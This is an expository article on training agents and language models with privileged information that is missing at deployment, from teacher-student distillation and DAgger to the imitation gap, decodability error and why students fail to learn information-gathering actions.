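# Training agents with privileged state that they will not have when deployed

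## How privileged state enters training

In training with privileged state, an agent learns with help from information that it will not have when deployed. This information often comes from a simulator, which records the exact position of every object it renders. *Learning by Cheating* (2019) first trained a driving program that was given the true layout of its surroundings and the true positions of all other traffic. It then used that program as the teacher for a second one, the student, which received only camera images and learned to imitate the teacher's driving. Only the student could be used in a real car, because the exact positions of everyone on a real street are not available.

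The positions in this example are privileged state. Privileged information is a wider term for anything that helps in training but is missing in deployment. NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information*, a page of robotics training material, lists ground friction and exact object poses among its examples. For a language model, privileged information may be the worked solution to a math problem.

### States, observations and beliefs

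Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot read the world's state directly. It receives an observation that depends on the state but may leave out much of it. The agent then takes an action and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and the world moves, partly by chance, to a new state. For the car, the state includes a pedestrian behind a parked van, but the observation is a picture of the van.

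In symbols, the state at step $t$ is $s_t$. The observation $o_t$ comes from a distribution $O(o_t \mid s_t)$, the action is $a_t$, the reward is $R(s_t, a_t)$, and the next state comes from $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Teacher and student differ in what the rule takes as input:

$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

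Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, call the teacher's rule a latent policy and the student's an executable policy, because the student's policy needs only what the agent has observed and done. The student's input includes the past because one image is rarely enough. For example, it takes several images in a row to show how fast something is moving.

The most that anyone could infer from that history is the belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states:

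$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Each new observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule. One takes the old belief, works out where the world could have moved since, and multiplies each candidate state by the probability that it would have produced the new observation:

$$b_t(s') \propto O(o_t \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody is standing behind the van, and the camera then picks up a moving shadow beneath it. If such a shadow appears 60% of the time when a person is there and 5% of the time when nobody is, the probability that someone is there rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%. A good student has to drive sensibly while unsure whether anyone is there, which its teacher never has to do because it reads the state, where the probability is always 0 or 100%.

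### A teacher, a critic or a reward

*Learning by Cheating* trains the student by imitation, using a privileged teacher's actions as targets. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this privileged policy learning and distinguishes it from privileged value learning, in which a critic receives the extra information.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a critic network can estimate future reward while an actor network holds the policy. Only the actor is deployed, so engineers can give the critic any input they like. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm this way to pick up a block. The actor received camera images with depth, while the critic received the positions and velocities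 of the arm's joints and of the block. The critic learned faster from those few numbers than it could have from pixels, so the actor improved faster too.

The critic's influence runs through a single quantity. In the version that *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) analyses, it is

$$\delta_t = R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$, a number just below one, discounts later rewards. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step went better than the critic's estimate and training makes the action more likely; if it is negative, less likely. The actor never receives the state, only this verdict on what it did. (A critic that reads the state alone can bias the actor's training, as Cai and colleagues note.)

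The same robot experiment also used privileged state in its reward. The arm earned a reward only when the block lay within a small distance of its target, which the simulator calculated from the true coordinates. In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024) describe reward as perhaps the most straightforward way to use privileged information, and note that nearly all reinforcement learning of robot control in simulation uses it this way. They also cite an example outside simulation, in which a robot learned to pour liquids by sight while thermal cameras measured the fluid level for the reward. Privileged state in the reward is easy to overlook because no reward is used after training, but the reward defines the task, whereas a critic only estimates how well the task is going.

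Real systems combine these routes, and some add others. For example, Hu and colleagues also gave the extra sensors to a world model, a learned simulator used to train the policy.

### How a student copies

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. A program records each observation together with the action the teacher took, and the student learns to predict the action from the observation by ordinary supervised learning. A well-known weakness of this method is that the student trains only on situations the teacher reached. Once the student makes a mistake, it may be in a situation the teacher never reached, where its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

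Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how a student's errors can compound. Suppose the student errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the teacher visits, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. Over a run of $T$ steps, the student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by up to $T^2\epsilon$, because an error can occur at any of the $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ steps after it. With 100 steps and one error per thousand steps, the extra penalty can reach 10.

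Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. After initial behaviour cloning, the student drives, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. The student then retrains on these situation-action pairs and all the earlier data, and the loop repeats. This training is on-policy because it uses the situations the student itself reaches. The extra cost now grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. With $u = 1$, the growing part of the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If even the teacher cannot recover from a single mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

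DAgger requires a teacher to label the situations the student reaches, and a human teacher may have to label thousands of them. A teacher inside a simulator can label them immediately and without human effort, which partly explains why DAgger and simulator teachers are so often used together. But the $\epsilon$ in the DAgger bound is the error of the best available student, and when the teacher acts on information the student cannot observe, that error may stay above zero however much data is collected. The remaining difference between the teacher's policy and the best possible copy is called the imitation gap.

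Often the student copies probabilities instead of single actions, a process called distillation. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's action probabilities is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to braking and 10% to driving on, while the student gives 50% to each. The forward KL, which puts the teacher first, is about 0.37 in natural logarithms, and the reverse KL, which puts the student first, is about 0.51. The order matters most when the teacher spreads its probability over several good options. Forward KL becomes large if the student gives any of them too little probability, so it pushes the student to cover them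 all. Reverse KL becomes large if the student puts probability where the teacher puts almost none, so a student can keep it low by concentrating on one good option.

### Learning to act and learning to see

A car that learns from images and rewards alone must work out both what the pixels mean and which manoeuvres lead to high reward. When a run ends in a crash, the reward does not show whether the car misread the scene or chose a bad manoeuvre. *Learning by Cheating* separates the two tasks by first training a teacher to act from a compact and complete description of the scene, then training a student to see, using images that each come with a correct action. Song and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which this kind of distillation converged faster and more stably than reinforcement learning without the hidden state.

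Access to the state during training also has a theoretical advantage. Song and colleagues study POMDPs in which the last $L$ observations and actions always suffice to work out the state. They report that without access to the state in training, a learner with $A$ possible actions may need on the order of $A^L$ samples in the worst case, or nearly ten million for five actions and ten steps. With access, there is an algorithm whose sample requirement grows only polynomially, with no such exponential term. However, the theorem covers only the most favorable case, in which the student can always work out the state from its recent history.

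Cost is a more everyday reason why some state is available only in training. Hu and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that fits a small training fleet with expensive lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, to improve the camera-only driving policies its customers will use.

### A language model as its own teacher

The teacher and the student can be the same language model. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). In one of its examples, the problem is to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, which ends in 14, and an instruction to understand that solution and then solve the problem in its own way.

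Training then goes as follows.

1. The student writes an answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens.
2. The same model, now with the solution in its prompt, processes the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The training program computes the forward KL between the teacher's probabilities and the student's at each position, and averages over the answer.
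4. The student's weights change so as to shrink that average. The teacher stays frozen as the model was before training.

With $x$ for the problem, $y^*$ for the solution and $\hat{y}$ for the student's answer, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|} \sum_{n=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\big)\right]$$

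The expectation is over problems and the student's own answers. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) also gives this formula as the standard objective. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, Robert and Qader (2026) show that it changes each token's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. The score rises if the student gives the token 20% and the teacher gives it 70%, and falls if those figures are reversed. The method is close to DAgger in that the student generates the answer and the teacher assesses each step.

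Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. On three sets of competition problems, the average score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rose from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps of OPSD, while GRPO reached 37.7% at its best. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 61.8% and reached 63.4% with OPSD and 64.0% with GRPO, a difference too small to rank the methods. OPSD needed one short answer per problem, while GRPO needed eight long ones. Robert and Qader add that each OPSD step takes about twice as long to compute, and that scores on contests of thirty questions are fragile. Teacher and student often differed more over stylistic words, such as those that connect steps of reasoning, than over the mathematics, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute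 to the training signal.

A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), appeared within days in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). Its teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from running its code, or a successful attempt at the same question. The basic formula uses the reverse KL divergence, but for stability the researchers used a symmetric variant and a teacher that slowly follows the student. On a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

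In their small worked example, the request is for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model writes one that includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in the prompt, the model lowers the probability of the few tokens responsible and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. But nothing in the request implied that $n$ should be left out. In the derivative problem, by contrast, a student with enough skill can work out the answer, 14, from the question alone. The loss function treats privileged information the same way whether the student could have worked it out or had no means of knowing it.

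### From pathology reports to self-distillation

The term "privileged" comes from *A new learning paradigm* by Vashist and Vapnik (2009), who wanted machine learning to use a teacher's comments and explanations. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on their work, lists their examples. In one, a classifier of biopsy images trains with the pathologist's written report on each image, but the reports are not available after training. In another, a program distinguishes blurry handwritten fives from eights, and the privileged information is an expert's poetic description of each digit, converted into scores for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness.

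Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined this idea with distillation, which until then had mostly been used to compress large models into small ones. Their method, generalised distillation, trains a teacher on the privileged descriptions and records the probabilities it gives to each label. It then trains a student on the ordinary inputs to match a mixture of those probabilities and the true labels. They considered having the student predict the privileged information first, but rejected this as the harder task. For example, writing a pathologist's report from an image is harder than saying whether the tissue is cancerous. They also briefly noted that reinforcement learning agents could use the same kind of imitation.

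Robotics adopted training with privileged state on a large scale. Pinto and colleagues introduced their privileged critic in 2017, *Learning by Cheating* followed in 2019, and from 2020 a series of projects successfully used privileged teachers to train legged robots. In January 2026, OPSD and SDPO applied the practice to language model reasoning. By August, Robert and Qader had counted more than two hundred works in the field OPSD opened, with models that handle images and agents that use tools as its largest branches.

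## What a student learns from a teacher that sees more

When the shadow appears under the parked van, a student with only a camera can at best estimate a 57% chance that a pedestrian is there. The teacher brakes if someone is there and drives on if nobody is, so it brakes in 57% of the training situations that look like this one to the student. A student that matches the teacher's action probabilities will therefore brake at random 57% of the time. A careful driver with the same view would slow down, but the student has no example of that to copy, because the teacher always knows whether the road is clear and has no reason to slow down as a precaution.

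### The average over hidden states

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that a perfect imitator always ends up with an average of this kind. Let $h$ be everything the student has observed and done so far. Many states can be consistent with the same $h$, and $\Pr(s \mid h)$ is the share of training situations with history $h$ in which the state is $s$. In on-policy training, these shares are the student's belief. In behaviour cloning, the shares can differ from that belief, because the past actions in $h$ are the teacher's and give information about what the teacher saw.

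Imitation usually minimises the cross-entropy between teacher and student. For one history $h$ this is

$$-\sum_s \Pr(s \mid h) \sum_a \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h)$$

The student's factor contains $h$ but not $s$, since the student has to act in the same way whichever state is the true one. The sum over states therefore involves only the teacher's factor, and carrying it out first gives

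$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid h) \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h), \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

The hidden state has dropped out, leaving the cross-entropy between the student's policy and a single distribution $\bar\pi$, the teacher's policy averaged over all the states that look alike to the student. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best imitator follows $\bar\pi$. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging. The result assumes that the student's network can represent any policy on $h$.

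With continuous actions and a squared-error loss, the student minimizes its loss by outputting the teacher's mean action across the hidden states it cannot tell apart. This can be worse than picking one of the teacher's actions at random. If the teacher swerves left around an obstacle in half of those states and right in the other half, the mean action is to steer straight into the obstacle.

### Poisoned Doors and the lighthouse

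Weihs and colleagues built a small game, Poisoned Doors, in which averaging works very badly. In the version with four doors, the first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which is the same in every episode. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. An agent that does not know which door gives 2 should learn the code, by trial and error if necessary, and earn 1 every time.

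The teacher can see where the 2 is and always opens that door. The imitator, to whom the three doors look the same, opens each with probability one third and expects

$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}$$

With $N$ doors the expected reward is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches −2 as $N$ grows. The teacher never enters the code, so a student that learns an average of the teacher's actions never enters it either. Even a student that always chose its most probable action would open one of the three poisoned doors.

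When Weihs and colleagues trained agents on the game, imitation scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, which is what an agent earns if it avoids the free doors but never finds the code. Combining the two, either one after the other or as a fixed mixture, reached only −0.17. Starting with imitation is a handicap here, because the agent first has to unlearn the habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by luck. The researchers' own method, ADVISOR, which imitates only where the student can reproduce the teacher's action, scored 1. (Each figure is the expected score of the best of ten random choices of training settings.)

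Their second example is a one-dimensional lighthouse. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor that runs from $-N$ to $N$, with the goal at one end. It can see only $i$ cells in each direction. The teacher knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. A good agent with limited sight would pick either end, walk until it could see that end, and turn back if the goal wasn't there. The imitator has seen the teacher go left and right equally often from every cell in the middle, so it moves left or right at random until it comes within $i$ cells of an end, and then heads for the goal.

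With $N = 10$ and $i = 1$, the teacher needs 10 steps. The good short-sighted agent needs 9 steps to see an end and then either 1 or 19 more, for an average total of 19. The imitator needs about 91, because a random walk takes 81 steps on average to get 9 cells from its starting point, and the remaining steps again average 10.

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. For each pair of ranges, they trained 25 students by behaviour cloning and tested each on 200 episodes. Students performed close to the best possible for their own range when the teacher had the same range, and much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. But the largest gaps in vision did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the gap only roughly predicts how much the student's performance suffers.

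These games were designed to make imitation fail, but something similar appears in more realistic tasks. When an agent had to find an object of a given category in a simulated home, imitation succeeded in 13.6% of episodes and reinforcement learning in 31.6%. When an agent received the coordinates of its goal, imitation succeeded 76.7% of the time and reinforcement learning 79.0%, and imitation took more direct routes. The averaging result may explain this difference, because a teacher that follows the shortest path to an object makes turns that depend on where the object is. A searching student doesn't know that, whereas a student with coordinates at least knows which way to go. But the two tasks also used different simulators and training budgets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

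### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

The same algebra splits the distillation loss in two. If training minimises the forward KL divergence, the average loss for a history $h$ is

$$\underbrace{\sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)}_{\text{fixed by what the student cannot observe}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid h)\big)}_{\text{removable by better fitting}}$$

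This follows from writing the ratio of teacher to student inside the logarithm as the ratio of teacher to average times the ratio of average to student, then summing over states. The student appears only in the second term. More data, a larger network or longer training can bring that term to zero, but the first term changes only if the student receives different observations or learns from a different teacher.

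At the van, the fixed part of the loss is about 0.68 in natural logarithms. A student that gave braking and driving on 50% each would have a total loss of about 0.69, so better fitting could lower it by only 0.01. That student would have learned nearly everything it could from this teacher, but an engineer who saw a loss of 0.69 might conclude that it had learned almost nothing.

A lower loss doesn't always mean a better policy, either. In Poisoned Doors, the perfect imitator has a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10, and an expected reward of −0.67. A student that enters the code 97% of the time and opens each of the other doors 1% of the time has a higher loss, about 4.6, but an expected reward of 0.95, so distillation would train it out of a good policy.

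The fixed part is zero when the teacher acts the same way in every state the student considers possible. Often this is because the history reveals the state, but it can also happen when the student confuses states that call for the same action. The car does not need to know whether there is a pedestrian two streets away, because its teacher drives the same either way. Privileged teachers can work very well in such conditions. On two grid mazes in the same study, imitation scored 0.88 and 0.96 out of a possible 1, so the students lost little by not seeing everything their teachers saw. Reinforcement learning scored 0 and 0.09 on the same mazes.

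### When the stakes differ between states

A teacher's action shows which choice is best in a state, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. Suppose there are two equally likely states that the agent cannot tell apart. The right action earns 1 in the first state and almost nothing in the second, and the wrong action earns 0 in both. The agent should always play the action that is right in the first state, which earns 0.5 on average. An agent that imitates the teacher plays each action half the time and earns about 0.25. Braking for a pedestrian who may not be there has the same structure, since a needless stop wastes a few seconds and a collision may kill someone.

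Cai and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a theorem. They measure how informative the observations are by a number between 0 and 1, here called $g$. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the distributions of observations they lead to must differ by at least $g$ times that amount. At $g = 1$ the observation reveals the state, and near 0 it may reveal almost nothing. For every $g$ below 1 and every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions in which the distilled policy earns less than the best available policy by at least

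$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-g)}{4}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with uninformative observations the lost reward can be close to a quarter of the maximum. Infinite data does not remove this loss, and neither does changing the policy that collects the training situations. The loss also remains for a broad family of measures of difference that the student might minimise, including both directions of KL divergence. On-policy training therefore cannot prevent this failure, which occurs in a single step, before errors can compound.

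Cai and colleagues also identify a condition under which distillation is safe. They call it the deterministic filter condition, and it requires that the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current state. It is equivalent to requiring that the full history always reveals the state. Their algorithm then has two parts:

1. Train a teacher on the true state with any standard method.
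2. Run the teacher in the simulator and learn a decoder, a function that returns the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation.

In deployment, the student decodes the state at every step, using the previous step's result, and does what the teacher would do in that state. If the chance of a decoding error anywhere in a run of $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon$, the student's expected total reward is at most $T\epsilon$ below the teacher's. Computing time and the number of samples needed both grow only polynomially, and the method doesn't require knowing in advance how many past observations the decoder will need.

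This kind of distillation had the highest average reward in all eight groups of randomly generated problems that met the condition. In one group with ten steps, its average reward was 7.26, compared with 6.41 for an ordinary privileged critic. Many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs, and the problems had only two or three states. The condition is also strict. The car fails it whenever the van blocks its view, because the car can't tell from its history whether someone is there.

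### Decodability error

Most real tasks fall between full knowledge of the state and the ignorance of Poisoned Doors. A robot with a camera can usually work out most of its situation most of the time. To cover this middle ground, Song and colleagues define the decodability error at step $t$ as

$$\epsilon_t = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the probability that the student's best guess about the state is wrong. It is 0.01 when the belief gives one state a probability of 99%, and it is 0.43 at the van. The expectation averages this probability over the histories that the student encounters.

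Decodability error limits how far a student can fall behind its teacher. Let $J$ be the expected total reward of a run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\tilde b_t$ be the student's own estimate of the belief, which may be wrong. Consider a student that draws a state at random from $\tilde b_t$ and does what the teacher would do there, which is policy averaging again. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - J(\pi_{\text{student}}) \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert b_t - \tilde b_t \rVert_1\big]$$

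The first sum accounts for the loss from not knowing the state, even for a student with a perfect belief. Its $\epsilon_t$ refers to the histories that such a student would meet. The factor of 2 comes from bounding the chance that the student draws a state different from the true one, since it goes wrong only in that case. Given the history, the true state also follows the distribution $b_t$, so the chance of a mismatch is $1 - \sum_s b_t(s)^2$, which is at most twice $1 - \max_s b_t(s)$. At the van, the chance of a mismatch is 0.49 and the bound allows 0.86.

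The second sum measures the effect of having the wrong belief. The vertical bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities over all states. A common cause of a wrong belief is a short memory. Many students receive only the last few images, so they miss information in earlier ones. Song and colleagues call the difference between the belief from the full history and the belief from the last $L$ steps the belief contraction error.

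Over 100 steps, an average decodability error of 0.1% makes the first sum 0.2, so a student with a perfect belief scores at most 0.2 less than its teacher. At 0.5% the sum reaches 1, and the bound guarantees nothing because no policy can score more than 1 below another. The bound is useful mainly for showing what distillation depends on. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same observations does not train the student to match a policy that sees the state, and its comparable guarantee includes the belief contraction error but not the decodability error.

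### Why random dynamics hurt distillation more

Song and colleagues compare the two errors in a model called the perturbed Block MDP. In a plain Block MDP, each observation can come from only one state, so a single observation reveals the state. In the perturbed version, this holds with probability $1 - \delta$ at each step. Otherwise, the observation comes from an arbitrary distribution and may mislead. A simple example is a sensor that reports the true state 95% of the time.

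Suppose the sensor reports on a switch that is equally likely to be on or off and never moves. One reading leaves a 5% chance of error. Two readings that agree reduce it to about 0.3%, and later readings soon outweigh an occasional false one. The same holds if the switch moves according to a fixed rule, because the agent can use the rule to work out what earlier readings imply about the switch's current position. Song and colleagues prove that with deterministic dynamics and small $\delta$, decodability error shrinks exponentially as the run goes on, so its sum over the whole run is of order $\delta$, however long the run lasts.

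Now suppose that somebody resets the switch at random before every reading. Past readings no longer help, so the 5% error stays at every step however long the student's memory is. Song and colleagues use this case to prove that distillation can fail at any memory length. The teacher always matches the switch. If readings have error rate $\delta$, a student matches it with probability at most $1 - \delta$ per step, so the chance of matching the teacher for all $T$ steps is at most $(1-\delta)^T$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this bound is about 37%.

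The best policy in this example is to trust the sensor. The distilled student does slightly worse. After a reading of "on", it assigns 99% probability to on and 1% to off, and it chooses the teacher's action for each state in those proportions. It therefore goes against the sensor 1% of the time, usually when the sensor is right, and makes almost twice as many mistakes. If one mistake ends the run, a policy that trusts the sensor completes 37% of 100-step runs and the distilled one about 14%. Always taking the most probable action would fix this student but would not help in Poisoned Doors.

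The example is easy for reinforcement learning because each step is a separate problem in which the agent only has to learn that following the sensor yields reward. In the perturbed Block MDP more generally, belief contraction error shrinks exponentially with the length of the memory, whether or not the dynamics are random. Engineers can therefore improve the performance of reinforcement learning by using a longer memory and more computation, but this may not work for distillation when the dynamics are random.

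### Walkers, dogs and humanoids

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on three simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks. A walker had to run, and a dog and a humanoid had to walk. The teacher learned from the exact state by reinforcement learning. Its students received the last three camera images and learned to copy the teacher by either behaviour cloning or DAgger. For comparison, the researchers also trained an agent directly on the images with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, over 50,000 episodes. They ran each experiment five times.

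They first checked how well images reveal the state by training networks on 2,000 of the teacher's runs to predict the state from one to five images. The error was largest at the start of a run and never disappeared. Angular velocities of the limbs were the hardest to predict, with errors of 0.64 to 0.82, where always guessing the average would score about 1. Joint angles and balance were much easier, with errors of 0.006 to 0.045. Some of this error may come from the networks or the amount of data, so the test does not prove that the images lack the information.

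Without added noise, the physics was deterministic and distillation did well. DAgger reached the best final performance on all three bodies and got there faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time spent training the teacher. Behaviour cloning kept up on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid.

As runs lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the shortfall grew strongly for behaviour cloning and more weakly for DAgger. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found that length had little effect on similar tasks where the student could represent the teacher's policy exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that much of the compounding error comes from the imitation gap itself, more than from a shortage of data. If so, recording more runs of the same teacher would not fix it.

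To make the dynamics random, they added Gaussian motor noise to every action of the humanoid and the dog, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning now had the advantage, which generally grew with the noise and was clear at the higher levels. Giving DAgger four images instead of two did not help. Reinforcement learning sometimes improved with more images, but it took longer to train.

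The direction of this result agrees with the theory, but the details fit less well. Longer memories helped reinforcement learning less than the model predicts, perhaps because observation errors in successive images are related, as when a limb stays out of view for several frames. Song and colleagues also estimated belief contraction error directly by comparing networks that received two to five images with one that received ten. The error fell only slightly with more images. It was highest for the dog, even though reinforcement learning came closest to the best achievable score on that body, and they have no explanation for this. The motor noise was also artificial, and none of the tasks required the agent to seek information. The experiments are good evidence that randomness changes which method works better on these bodies, but weaker evidence that decodability error is the whole reason.

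### Teachers trained with more noise

Decodability error counts every confusion between states, including the harmless ones. Song and colleagues therefore also define an action-prediction error, which replaces the probability of the most likely state with the probability of the teacher's most likely action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_a \bar\pi(a \mid h)\big]$$

It can replace decodability error in the bound, and it is never larger when the teacher is deterministic. It also depends on the teacher, which suggests that we could improve distillation without changing the student by using a teacher that takes similar actions in similar states, since such a teacher is easier to copy.

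One way to get such a teacher is to add motor noise during its training. A driver with perfect control can pass the van with 10 centimetres to spare or a metre, and if both earn the same reward, its choice may vary between nearly identical situations. A driver whose steering wheel shakes has to keep to the middle of the gap, which moves very little between those situations. The student can then be slightly wrong about the situation and still steer correctly.

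Song and colleagues trained teachers at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each into students that would act at a noise level of 0.2. The teacher trained at 0.2 was by design the best one for that environment, but some teachers trained with more noise had lower action-prediction error, and their students earned more reward, by a wide margin on the humanoid and a modest one on the dog. Adding noise helps only up to a point, because with too much there may be no safe middle to aim for, and the best actions in neighbouring states can become less similar again. When the researchers removed the noise from the students' environment, the best teacher to copy was the one trained without noise.

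## Why the student does not learn to look

A driver who cannot see behind the van can brake, drive on, or creep forward until the camera has a view past it and then decide. Creeping forward is information gathering, which means acting to learn something. The teacher never does this, because it takes time and would reveal nothing the teacher doesn't already know, so a student that learns the average of the teacher's actions does not learn to look.

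### An action with zero weight

*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen et al., 2026) reduces the problem to a game with three actions. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The player can answer 0, answer 1, or inspect, which reveals the bit but subtracts a small amount from the reward. A correct answer earns 1. If inspecting subtracts 0.1, a student that always inspects before answering earns 0.9, while one that never inspects earns at most 0.5 on average. The teacher can see the bit, so it answers immediately and earns 1. Half of its demonstrations are "0" and half are "1", so a student that imitates it guesses and earns 0.5 on average.

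One might hope to fix this by giving some demonstrations more weight than others. If the demonstrations from state $s$ have weight $w(s) \ge 0$, the student that minimises the forward KL divergence follows

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\, w(s)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)}{\sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\, w(s)}$$

When $a$ is "inspect", the teacher's probability is zero in every state, so the numerator is zero whatever the weights. With reverse KL, the loss is infinite if the student gives inspecting any probability. If the teacher instead gives inspecting at most a 1% probability in every state, the best student under forward KL also gives it at most 1%. On-policy training doesn't help, because the teacher labels every new situation with a direct answer.

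Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call a teacher "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it get more reward than any policy without that information could. No learning algorithm can make the student reproduce such a teacher's behaviour, so the student should instead learn the best policy that uses only what it can observe. The paper gives conditions that a teacher must meet before a student can recover that policy from its advice alone. When the conditions fail, the student also needs rewards from the environment. Their method for such cases, ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), beat strong baselines in grid worlds and in a first-person 3D game.

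ADVISOR, the method with which Weihs and colleagues solved Poisoned Doors, uses rewards only where the student cannot copy the teacher, so it can fail when the student needs to look earlier in the task. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one of two rooms at the far end of a corridor, and a notice behind it gives the room number. The teacher already knows the room, so it walks forward in every episode. The student can copy that first step perfectly, so ADVISOR trains it to imitate the step and ignores the reward there. The student then reaches the two doors without having read the notice. According to Dai and colleagues, an example by Walsman and colleagues defeats ADVISOR in this way. ADVISOR could succeed in the three-action game because the student fails to copy the teacher at the moment when it should inspect.

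### Planning as if all doubt will vanish

A much older planning method, QMDP, has a similar blind spot. It is usually credited to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. Exact planning under partial observability is intractable in general, so QMDP first solves the easier problem in which the agent can see the state. The solution gives a value $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on, with the state always in view. The agent then averages these values over its belief and takes the best action:

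$$\pi_{\text{QMDP}}(b) = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s, a)$$

Unlike an average of the teacher's actions, this takes the stakes into account, so at the van a QMDP agent would always brake if its only other option were to drive on. But $Q$ assumes that the agent will know the state from the next step on. Spaan explains in a 2012 textbook chapter on POMDPs that this is why QMDP policies do not take informative actions. Under that assumption, the agent has no reason to give up reward for information it will soon have anyway.

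In the three-action game, QMDP chooses to inspect, but only because it assumes that the agent will know the bit at the next step, whether or not the action reveals it. Inspecting has a value of 0.9, and each guess has an average value of 0.5. If we add a fourth action, waiting, which has a penalty of 0.01 and reveals nothing, the same assumption gives it a value of 0.99. The agent therefore waits, learns nothing, faces the same calculation again, and waits forever.

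Spaan also describes a small problem from Parr and Russell in which two states look identical. To tell them apart, the agent must step away to a place that looks different depending on where it started, then step back. The two steps leave the world as it was and change only the agent's belief, so they are very hard to plan for using values that assume the agent knows the full state.

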